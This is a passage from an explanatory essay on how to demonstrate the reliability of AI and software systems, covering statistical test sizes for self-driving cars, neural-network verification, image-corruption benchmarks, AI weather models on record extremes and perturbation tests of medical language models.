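Testers may not know how strongly their trials are related. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses what an assessor who doubts that successive miles are independent can conclude about a self-driving car. It finds that confidence can grow closer to certainty after a few failures than after a perfect record. A plausible reason is that a long clean record could come from trials that all repeat one another, whereas an isolated failure followed by many successes shows that they do not. Failures in a row require more further testing than the same number of scattered failures.

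### Covering an envelope

The pedestrian-warning envelope in the opening section had five factors. If each had four levels, there would be 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Bounding the failure rate at 1% in each combination takes about 300 trials without a failure, or roughly 307,000 trials in all. At two minutes per trial, this would take 14 months of continuous driving.

Even this many trials is too few for a claim about all 1,024 combinations at once. A combination that fails slightly more than 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing, so if every combination were that bad, about 51 would still pass. The standard correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the 1,024 bounds, so each combination needs 988 clean trials and the total rises to about a million.

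Software testers have long used far fewer tests by choosing them so that every pair of levels from two different factors appears in at least one test. With five factors of four levels each, there are 160 such pairs. Each test contains ten of them, and 16 tests can cover all 160 without repeating any. Sixteen is the minimum, because any two factors have 16 pairs of levels between them and each test covers only one of those.

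Sixteen tests could well have caught the Accord's problem, which involved only two factors, darkness and high-visibility clothing. They are less likely to catch a failure that needs three. If a system misses only a child on an unlit road when the lens is dirty, a given set of 16 tests has a one-in-four chance of including that combination. The tests also cover each pair of conditions only once. The Malibu stopped in time in one of its five night runs with the dummy in ordinary clothes, so a single run might easily have made it look safe.

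Pairwise testing finds faults but gives very little information about how often a system fails. Sixteen clean trials would leave a possible failure rate of up to 17% even if they were drawn at random from real use, and pairwise trials are not. To show only that the average failure rate in real use is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 clean trials that follow the operational profile, however many combinations the envelope contains.

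### Representative tests and stressful ones

Wiesbrock argues that only representative tests can support a claimed accuracy, and gives the example of a program that tells cats from dogs, correctly identifying 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 pictures of cats and 900 of dogs and gets 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and with that mix the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers ran their tests correctly, but their figures don't match the accuracy a German customer would experience.

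The mix is harder to specify for a real envelope. Wiesbrock, whose main example is a driverless train, starts by listing everything that can appear in a scene and its properties, such as the curvature of the track or the strength of the wind. This divides the envelope into classes of situation, each of which then needs a probability. There are far too many combinations to write down a probability for each, so the modeler states how often each property occurs by itself and how some depend on others. For example, fewer pedestrians are out in the rain. An algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations, and the tester draws test cases from the resulting distribution.

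The classes should be fine enough that the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can achieve this systematically, but argues that a rough model of use is better than none and cites experiments in support. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) describes one such experiment, with a program that recognises attributes of pedestrians in photographs. The experiment compared a combinatorial test set with sets that followed the frequencies in the data. Whether those frequencies were exact or estimated made little difference. Because all the test sets came from the program's training data, the experiment shows how the choice of test set changes the measured score, but not how accurate the program would be on new photographs.

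Those who prefer stressful tests object that representative ones include too few difficult cases. If fog makes up 1% of use, 300 representative trials will include about three in fog. A system that fails in a third of foggy cases has roughly a 30% chance of passing all three.

Wiesbrock accepts that even a representative average can hide a problem. Suppose a train may miss at most one in 100 million people on the track. A detector that misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin averages about one in 100 million if the two groups are equally common. Wiesbrock would therefore apply the requirement to each group separately. This is surely right, but each group then needs a full set of trials, which brings back much of the testing that representative sampling had avoided.

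Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that passing an extreme test does not assure that software will work in ordinary use. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will hold the normal load, but software fails because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress. They therefore regard stress testing as more useful for debugging than for evaluation. The IIHS lighting tests support their argument, since the Honda CR-V slowed less under 20 lux of street lighting than under a dimmer 10 lux.

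Much of the dispute goes away if testers keep the two aims apart. Stressful tests, including computer searches of a simulator for failures, are good at finding problems to fix, while representative tests estimate how often users will meet those problems. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) takes this approach with a program that finds underwater waves in satellite radar images. It reports separate figures for a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, a test set in which waves are as common as in real use, and actual operation.

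### Testing rare conditions heavily and reweighting

A tester can also run rare conditions far more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling:

Estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *w*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

The sum runs over all *n* trials. The value *f*(*x*) is 1 if the system fails in trial *x* and 0 otherwise. The weight *w*(*x*) is the trial condition's share of real use divided by its share of the test.

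Suppose fog makes up 1% of use, and a tester makes 500 runs in fog and 500 in clear weather. The system fails 50 times in fog and once in clear weather. The raw failure rate of 5.1% overstates the rate in actual use because half the runs were in fog. Each foggy run has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each clear run 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted failure rate is therefore (50 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98)/1,000, or about 0.3%.

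The tester has a good estimate of the failure rate in fog, 10%, based on 50 failures. A representative test of the same size would have included about ten foggy runs, with perhaps one failure among them. But a single failure in clear weather now accounts for two-thirds of the estimated overall failure rate. To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, the tester would put about 6% of the runs in fog. Heavy testing of rare conditions improves an overall estimate most when those conditions cause most of the failures.

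The weights can also be wrong. If fog turned out to make up 3% of use, the estimate would rise from 0.3% to about 0.5%. The tester could recalculate it without driving again, and could do the same for a customer in a foggier region. Wiesbrock proposes reweighting old test results this way when a developer already has a labelled collection that doesn't match real use. This works only if the collection includes every kind of situation that occurs with any real frequency. For example, reweighting can't show how the system performs in snow if nobody tested it in snow. Staged fog also has to resemble the fog on the road.

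### Very low failure rates

Some systems need failure rates so low that even an ideal test isn't feasible. A common requirement for critical equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what testing would involve for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, which is more than a million years of testing one copy, or 114 years of testing 10,000 copies at once. A reliable estimate would require more than one failure.

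They then examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how reliability improves as programmers fix faults. In an earlier experiment, the chance that a program would fail on a given input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six corrections. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing. Later faults take longer to find because they cause failures less often, and fixing each one improves reliability by less.

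The other shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each of which fails on one input in a million, and the system fails only if two versions fail together. If they fail independently, that happens about three times in a trillion inputs. But in an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Two neural networks processing images of a road in thick fog would probably have the same problem. Measuring how often versions fail together takes as many trials as testing the whole system.

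Butler and Finelli's figures apply to systems that make about ten decisions a second. By their formula, a system that makes one decision a day needs only 1.3 years of testing for the same requirement, if each test takes a tenth of a second. They doubt that many real-time systems could benefit, since slower systems usually do more work per decision. An alert that scores each patient once a day might benefit more, though testers would still need the right answer for every test case.

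*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied the clean-trial formula to self-driving cars. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Larger fleets now cover that distance much faster, but the number of miles required is the same.

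That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If they were 20% safer, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. More common events take far fewer miles to test. The clean-trial formula gives 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. But a low crash rate doesn't prove a low death rate, because the crashes a self-driving car avoids may not be the ones that kill people.

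Computers are much faster than they were in 1993, so testers can now run enormous numbers of simulated trials. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that this has eased the shortage of trials, but say that doubt then shifts to whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers are right. If a simulator models fog unrealistically, even a billion simulated miles are weak evidence of how a system will perform in real fog. They also deny that their earlier paper set one numerical limit for all software. What a tester can show depends on the system, the money available and the evidence.

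IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Designers can instead rely less on software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for British nuclear plants that nobody should assume critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms then have to provide the rest of the protection. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is often feasible.

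### What earlier evidence can save

A confidence level of 95% means that a system which doesn't meet the claim would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. This is different from the probability that the system meets the claim, which can't be worked out from the test alone. To estimate that probability, an assessor also needs a view of the system's reliability from before the test, which they can then update with the result using Bayes' theorem.

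Trials without a failure change a belief about the failure rate quite slowly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers tests that try to provoke harmful answers from a language model. Suppose the rate of harmful answers is either 1% or 0.5%. Doubling the odds in favour of 0.5% takes 138 prompts without a harmful answer, and multiplying those odds by ten takes 458.

Littlewood and Strigini show how little an assessor with no prior opinion can conclude from failure-free testing. They calculate that a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 but only a 0.1% chance of another million. An assessor who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that the system has an even chance of running for a million must have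 thought the chance was nearly even before testing began.

A strong prior belief can still reduce the testing needed when the target is within reach. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, imagine an assessor who is 90% sure that a self-driving car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor knows nothing about the remaining 10%, so they assume the worst case, a car only just worse than human drivers, which is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% certainty. The test therefore has to multiply the odds by only about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million.

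An assessor who is only 10% sure starts with odds of 1 to 9. The test must then multiply those odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. A cautious prior can therefore require more test miles than RAND's approach, which uses no prior.

So the reduction in testing depends on whether the 90% figure is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the figure could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. A developer's record is a weaker basis. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini, someone with no other information would need to see eight out of eight similar projects succeed to expect a 90% chance of success in the next. A project counts as a success only if its product achieved the very low failure rate, and hardly any developer has the data to show that.

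Even with prior evidence, the assessor above has no basis for any claim beyond the goal of 100 times safer, however far the cars drive. Once people have died, this cautious method also requires a great deal of driving. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' method needs 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for the conventional calculation.

Software updates complicate testing further, because the earlier results come from a different version. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the evidence can carry over when a car that has driven 69 million clean miles gets new software or moves to a new city. If the assessor is certain that the change has not made the car less safe, it needs no more miles. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. Developers who update their cars every few weeks would find it hard to drive that many miles between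 updates.

### Proofs about neural networks

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs without any trials. Verifying a neural network means proving that its output has a stated property for every input in a stated range. In many networks, each neuron outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, so the network applies a linear formula within each region of the range. A verification program can rule out violations in large groups of regions at once, then split up the remaining groups and check them. If it rules out violations in every region, the property holds throughout the range. Otherwise, it may produce a counterexample or run out of time.

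The best-known case is ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers replaced a very large table of advice with 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speed of each aircraft. It then scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Testing every combination of 100 values per input would take 10 billion trials per network and still leave the values in between untested.

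In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks with a verification program called Reluplex. For 42 of the 45, they proved that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network never rates "clear of conflict" as the best advice. They also found a counterexample to another property. When the aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, one network should have repeated that advice or reported no conflict, but for some inputs it did neither.

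These proofs concern the numbers that reach the network. If a faulty sensor places the other aircraft to the left when it is straight ahead, the network may give the advice that the proof guarantees for an aircraft on the left. Littlewood and Strigini made this objection to software proofs in general, because a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Proofs can also contain errors, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

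Verification programs have improved a great deal since Reluplex. By 2025 the leading ones, such as α,β-CROWN, could handle some image-recognition networks with millions of parameters. But properties are harder to state for images than for aircraft positions, because nobody can write down a formula that describes every picture containing a pedestrian. Researchers usually start from one picture that the network classifies correctly and prove that no small change to its pixels alters the answer. The proof might allow every pixel to change by up to 2/255, which is less than 1% of the range from black to white.

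Fog changes pixels much more than that. In a simple model, moderate fog replaces half the light from an object with pale grey. If that grey is 80% of the way from black to white, a black coat moves 40% of the way to white, a change about 50 times larger than the proof allows. Widening the proof to cover changes that large in every pixel would not help, because the range would then include images in which the coat is the same shade as the road behind it and the pedestrian has disappeared. No working detector could give the same answer for all the images in that range.

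A verifier can instead check only the images that the fog formula produces, from thin fog to thick. This is more useful, but real fog is denser further away, scatters light from headlights and can leave water on the lens. The proof also covers only fogged versions of the original pictures, so a claim about other pedestrians still depends on how many pictures there were and how they were chosen.

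## Experiments with degraded inputs and unfamiliar conditions

A proof covers only changes that someone can write as a formula, so engineers mostly study fog, blur and noise by experiment. They take inputs with known correct answers, degrade them step by step, and record how the system's mistakes increase.

### Severity curves

The tester uses the same system, alert threshold and set of labelled cases throughout, some with the condition and some without. They apply one degradation, such as blur, to every case at several levels of severity, often five. At each level, they calculate the miss rate and the false alarm rate, then plot both against severity. Because only the degradation changes, the tester can attribute any rise in errors to it.

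When the condition being detected is rare, a curve of overall accuracy would look almost flat. If thick fog raised the hypothetical alert system's miss rate from 10% to 87% and left its false alarm rate at 5%, accuracy would fall only from 94.9% to 93.4%.

How errors increase as conditions worsen matters as much as how many there are. If errors rise gradually, weather slightly worse than the tester planned for will do slightly more harm, but if they jump, it could make the system useless. *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports a jump for a program that identifies plant diseases from photographs. The program was 99.6% accurate on clean images and stayed above 90% through the first four levels of blur, then fell to 64% at the fifth. With JPEG compression, it stayed above 95% for four levels, then fell to 68%. The average loss under compression was only 7.7 percentage points, but that combines losses of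 about 1.7 points at each of the first four levels with 32 at the last. Five levels are too few to show where the collapse begins, so a tester who finds one should add more levels around it.

In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) ran a finer test on five image-recognition networks. He degraded 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, in ten ways, at ten levels each. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, though some curves fell much more steeply than others, and Lohn concluded that such networks are less brittle than they are reputed to be. The results depended on both the network and the kind of degradation. Two networks handled darker and brighter images comparatively well, while one that handled noise well did badly on those images. All five did worse when many small patches hid part of the picture than when one large patch hid the same area, which suggests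 that snow could cause problems for networks used in driving.

Average accuracy can decline gradually even when the individual failures are sudden. The network gets any one photograph either right or wrong, and if it starts to fail on each photograph at a different level of blur, the accuracy curve for all 1,000 will slope gently. A driver approaching a pedestrian in thickening fog may get a warning at one moment and none the next.

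Severity levels are also software settings, and they may not match the difficulty of the task. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that the same nominal level may affect models differently. A higher level can even reduce error. In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) tested programs that work out a camera's path from its video. As simulated rain increased from level 1 to level 5, one program's position error fell from 112 to 88 metres. The rain had changed which details of the scene the program could use.

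One remedy is to tie the levels to real measurements. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for crowd-counting programs, compares its simulated rain and snow with photographs of real bad weather. Each level must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real photographs on the chosen image statistics. Testers of a pedestrian warning system could define fog levels by visibility in metres, then use weather records to estimate how often each level occurs.

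At the highest levels of corruption, a failure may reveal nothing about the system because the image no longer contains the answer. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the top level of a standard set of corruptions because the damage often hides the object. Showing the same images to people helps determine whether the task is still possible. If it isn't, testers can instead check whether the system reports that it cannot see enough to answer.

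### ImageNet-C and its successors

Until 2019, researchers chose their own image corruptions, which made results hard to compare and easy to cherry-pick. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a standard set called ImageNet-C. It applies 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation photographs. The corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, weather effects such as snow, frost and fog, and digital damage such as heavy compression. Researchers were not supposed to train their networks on these corruptions, because the test was meant to measure how a network handles damage absent from its training data.

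Some corruptions are harder than others, so the summary score compares each network with AlexNet, an older one:

Corruption error = (sum of the network's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities)

The mean corruption error averages a network's error relative to AlexNet's over the 15 corruptions, and is usually given as a percentage. ResNet-50, a newer network, scored 76.7, so it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. On clean images it made only 55% as many (an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%), so its advantage was smaller on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculated a relative score, which first subtracts each network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones. By that measure, networks had not become more robust since AlexNet, although they had become more accurate.

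The summary score adds up the five severities, which can hide a collapse in performance at the highest, and it gives all 15 corruptions equal weight. A buyer in a city where it never snows should ignore the snow results and may care far more about glare, which the set leaves out. The separate curves, weighted by the buyer's own operational profile, would be more useful.

The benchmark is also dated. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that newer models learn from huge collections of web images, which already include blurred, foggy and badly compressed pictures. A high score may therefore show only that a model trained on similar images. This matters if a user treats the score as evidence about untested conditions, but not if the user only wants a system that works in blur.

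Li and colleagues invented six highly artificial distortions that the models had probably never encountered. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with unrelated image patches, or "stickers". They tested 58 models on 16 broad categories such as dogs and boats. One large model correctly classified 99.8% of the clean images but only 45% of the mosaics and 25% of the images with stickers.

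To check whether the scores were low because the distortions had destroyed the information, Li and colleagues trained the same model on distorted images. Its accuracy rose to 81% on mosaics and 67% on stickers, so much of the information was still there. They also ran 11,400 trials with 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, but people did better than every model on the strongest vertical lines.

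People and models often made mistakes on different images, so a person checking a system's output might catch errors that a second model would repeat. However, LAION-C includes distortions that cameras don't produce, such as turning an image into a mosaic of other photographs, so a good score on it is only indirect evidence of how a system will perform under real operating conditions.

### Does artificial damage predict real conditions?

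Artificial fog is cheap and easy to control, but in real fog the traffic, the light and the camera's exposure change too. A system that does well in the simulation may therefore not do well there.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, gave the question its first large test, with 204 networks and 213 test conditions. They began by separating robustness from general accuracy. Suppose one network's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on new images, while another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both, but the first has lost much less. Among ordinary networks, accuracy on the standard test predicts accuracy on new images very closely, so Taori and colleagues fitted a line to that relationship and measured how far each network rose above it:

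Effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy that the line predicts

They then tested whether networks that handled artificial corruptions unusually well also did unusually well on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that reproduces ImageNet's original test set. The correlation was weak, at 0.24, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Training on larger and more varied collections was the main thing that helped, but it didn't always work. One network trained on 300 times the usual amount of data did no better on the new photographs than its accuracy on the original test set predicted.

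Taori and colleagues showed that resistance to simulated damage does not carry over to new data in general, such as images from another hospital. The new photographs differed from the old ones in subtle ways, and none of the natural test sets was a collection of foggy or snowy scenes, so the study did not test whether resistance to simulated fog predicts resistance to real fog. The researchers allowed that resistance to particular corruptions might predict resistance to particular natural changes.

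*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) comes closer to that question. It tests programs that label every part of a street scene, comparing their scores on simulated corruptions and on real images taken in adverse conditions. The correlation was very strong, and the paper concludes that developers don't need to photograph bad weather. However, it correlates raw performance, and a better program tends to score higher on both sets, as Taori and colleagues warned, so part of the correlation may reflect general quality. The correlation was also between averages over all the corruptions, and the match was worse for some individual conditions.

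Thomas and colleagues looked at whether the simulation would lead an engineer to choose the right tracker. They compared two neural-network trackers, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, on the same drive with different kinds of simulated damage. DPVO did better in 30 of 43 comparisons that used simple effects unrelated to the scene's depth, such as changes in brightness. DROID-SLAM did better in all 33 comparisons that used effects that depend on depth or other physical structure, such as fog that thickens with distance. An engineer who used only the simple effects would probably have picked DPVO.

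They then compared a combined simulation, which added a change in contrast to each effect, with recordings from real drives:

| Simulated condition | Better tracker in simulation | Real condition | Better tracker on the real drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | DROID-SLAM, by 18.0 m | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM, by 16.4 m |
| Fog | DROID-SLAM, by 2.3 m | Cloudy winter morning | DROID-SLAM, by 5.2 m |
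| Changed brightness | DROID-SLAM, by 5.5 m | Cloudy evening | DPVO, by 10.9 m |

The simulation correctly predicted the better tracker in two conditions but not in the evening, perhaps because it left out headlights, camera noise and automatic exposure. But each real condition was tested on a single drive along a different route, and the better tracker varied by route even in clean video, so the evening result could be due to the route. It is safest to use simulated damage to find weaknesses and narrow the choice of trackers, then run a smaller set of tests in the real condition.

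### Withholding part of the envelope from training

A tester can also make a condition unfamiliar by removing it from the training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an AI model that learns to forecast the weather from a reconstruction of past global weather. They tested whether a model that had seen only weak cyclones could forecast strong ones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it does not appear in the record.

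Sun and colleagues measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. They trained one version of the model on all the data for 1979–2015. For a second version, they removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics dropped below 988 hPa, which excluded roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. Losing that quarter of the data might hurt performance by itself, so for a third version they removed a random quarter but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and tested them all on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023.

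The version trained without strong storms failed on them. Its forecast pressures rarely dropped below 980 hPa, while a Category 5 storm in this dataset goes below 970. When a forecast began with the storm already strong, the model predicted that it would weaken. The version trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well as the one trained on all of it, so the missing storms caused the failure rather than the smaller dataset. The errors were also dangerous false negatives, since a forecaster would have prepared for a moderate storm.

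Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. All three versions were about equally good at forecasting global weather and weaker cyclones, and the version without strong storms predicted the paths of Category 5 cyclones about as well as the full one.

Sun and colleagues then removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific. These models did much better on Category 5 storms in that basin, and many of their pressure forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. The models had apparently learned from similar storms elsewhere. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure were also in the training data but did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them. A developer who can't collect examples of a rare condition in one place may therefore be able to use examples from another, provided the underlying process is the same.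 GraphCast, another AI model, predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) suggest that it may have drawn on similar past events in other regions.

The experiment's great strength is that Sun and colleagues controlled exactly which data the model was trained on. But they tested a single model design, and they say only that they expect other AI weather models to behave the same way.

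### Record-breaking weather as a natural test

Zhang and colleagues tested three leading AI weather models on real record-breaking events from 2018 and 2020. An event counted as a record if the temperature or wind at a point on the globe went beyond anything recorded there in the same month between 1979 and 2017. They compared the models with HRES, the European weather centre's main physics-based forecast. The AI models were usually more accurate in ordinary weather, but HRES was more accurate for records at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records, and the further the heat exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it.

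Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural problem with conditions beyond their training data. Two studies from October 2026 dispute this. They mainly object that each AI model issued a single forecast and was trained to minimize squared error, so its best forecast was the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the temperature in five days is equally likely to be 38°C or 44°C, and the local record is 42°C. The average is 41°C, so the model forecasts no record even if it has correctly learned that there is a 50% chance of one. HRES simulates one possible future, so it will sometimes forecast 44°C.

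A fairer test uses models that produce many possible forecasts, known as an ensemble, and checks the probability they give to a record. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, did this for heat in 2022. Using a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms, they found that two AI ensembles beat the European centre's physics-based ensemble by 21% and 24% on three-day forecasts. They also reported the two kinds of error separately:

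| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records that occurred for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

After a simple statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble misses few records, but the second column shows that this is partly because it forecasts too many. The first column alone would make the corrected ensemble look as good as the AI ones.

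*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with the same physics-based one. The AI ensembles predicted record heat and cold better at nearly every forecast length, and for heat their lead grew with the margin by which the old record was broken. For wind, their advantage shrank with more extreme records and longer forecasts. WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021, so weather that beat the records of 1979–2017 was not always new to it. To close this gap in the evidence, the study counted only weather that beat every value up to 2021.

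The two studies disagree about the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast too many of the most extreme ones. The studies used different datasets as the truth, which may explain the disagreement. Van Velthoven and colleagues also re-examined the older single forecasts and found that changing only the reference data could reverse the ranking of the models, so a test's results can depend on the source of its labels even when it has millions of cases.

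AI weather forecasts are still less reliable for strong cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast the location of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble did. But it underestimated the strongest winds, which the ensemble forecast more accurately. More relevant training data seems to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which is trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. Its forecasts of storm intensity are better than those of specialised physics-based models, and forecasters have had access to them since June 2025.

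These results are compatible with the withheld-cyclone experiment. A local heat record may resemble heat from another region in a model's training data, whereas Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for the entire tropics. The newer studies show that a failure in one generation of models is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

### Altered patient messages and exam questions

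Language models receive text, which people can degrade with typos, odd formatting or an unusual tone. A tester can alter a message without changing its medical content, so the right answer stays the same and any change in the advice is a fault. (Testers of AI agents do something similar by rephrasing their instructions.)

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues altered patients' messages in nine ways. Some changes added typos or extra spaces, some made the tone uncertain or dramatic, and some changed or removed the patient's gender. They gave the messages to GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine, and asked whether each patient should manage the problem at home, come in for a visit or receive a resource such as a laboratory test. The models recommended managing at home about 7–9% more often when the messages were altered.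 Dramatic and informal language had the largest effect.

The direction of the change matters more than its size. If typos made a model err more often but equally in both directions, some patients would get unnecessary appointments and others would miss necessary ones. A consistent shift towards advising patients to stay at home mainly adds false negatives. The shift also falls most heavily on people who are hurried, anxious or not fluent in the language, and a test set of neatly edited messages would leave them out.

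Suhana Bedi and colleagues altered exam questions instead, in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They took multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the correct answer with "none of the other answers", which then became correct. A clinician checked that the new version still made sense, leaving 68 questions. Accuracy fell for all six models:

| Model | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
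|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 |

The models may have partly learned to recognise familiar answers. If they had worked out each case from the medical facts, removing the familiar answer should have mattered less. The two models whose scores fell least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the two designed to reason at length before answering. But the new questions may also be harder, since whoever answers has to rule out every other option with confidence. Giving both versions to doctors would help to separate the two explanations. The sample is also small, and DeepSeek-R1's fall amounts to six questions.

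All these models came out before the spring of 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so the figures are not reliable estimates for a model on sale in late 2026. The method is still useful because it needs only the original and altered texts, and a hospital can repeat it each time a supplier changes the model.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

If a system could recognise input that it handles badly, it could abstain and pass the case to a person. Lohn describes three ways to try to detect such input: comparing it with the training data, checking how confident the model is in its answer, and examining the model's internal workings. Testers measure a detector by how often it flags unfamiliar input and how often it wrongly flags familiar input.

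A model's confidence is the easiest signal to obtain, but it is least reliable on degraded inputs, when users need it most. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia, Emily Fertig and colleagues tested several methods of estimating model uncertainty on corrupted images, including ImageNet-C. As the corruption became more severe, both the answers and the stated probabilities generally became less accurate. Combining several separately trained networks worked best, but did not fully prevent this decline.

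Agreement between networks can mislead too. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, Sun and colleagues ran their model trained without strong cyclones 255 times, combining five trained networks with 51 slightly different starting conditions. Every run predicted that the storm would weaken at first, but it grew into a Category 5 hurricane. A check for disagreement over whether the storm would initially strengthen or weaken would have found none. Comparing the input with the training data might have worked once the storm was strong, because its pressure was by then lower than any in the model's training data for the tropics. A day or two earlier, the input still looked ordinary, even though the storm was about to become stronger than any tropical storm in that data.

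Unfamiliar inputs are also harder to catch when they resemble familiar ones. In 2021 Stanislav Fort and colleagues trained a detector on one collection of small photographs and tested it on spotting photographs from a similar collection with different categories. They raised the area under the ROC curve from 85% to 96%. Even at 96%, if the scores follow bell curves of equal spread, a detector that catches 95% of the unfamiliar images will also reject about 20% of the familiar ones, compared with 57% for a detector at 85%.

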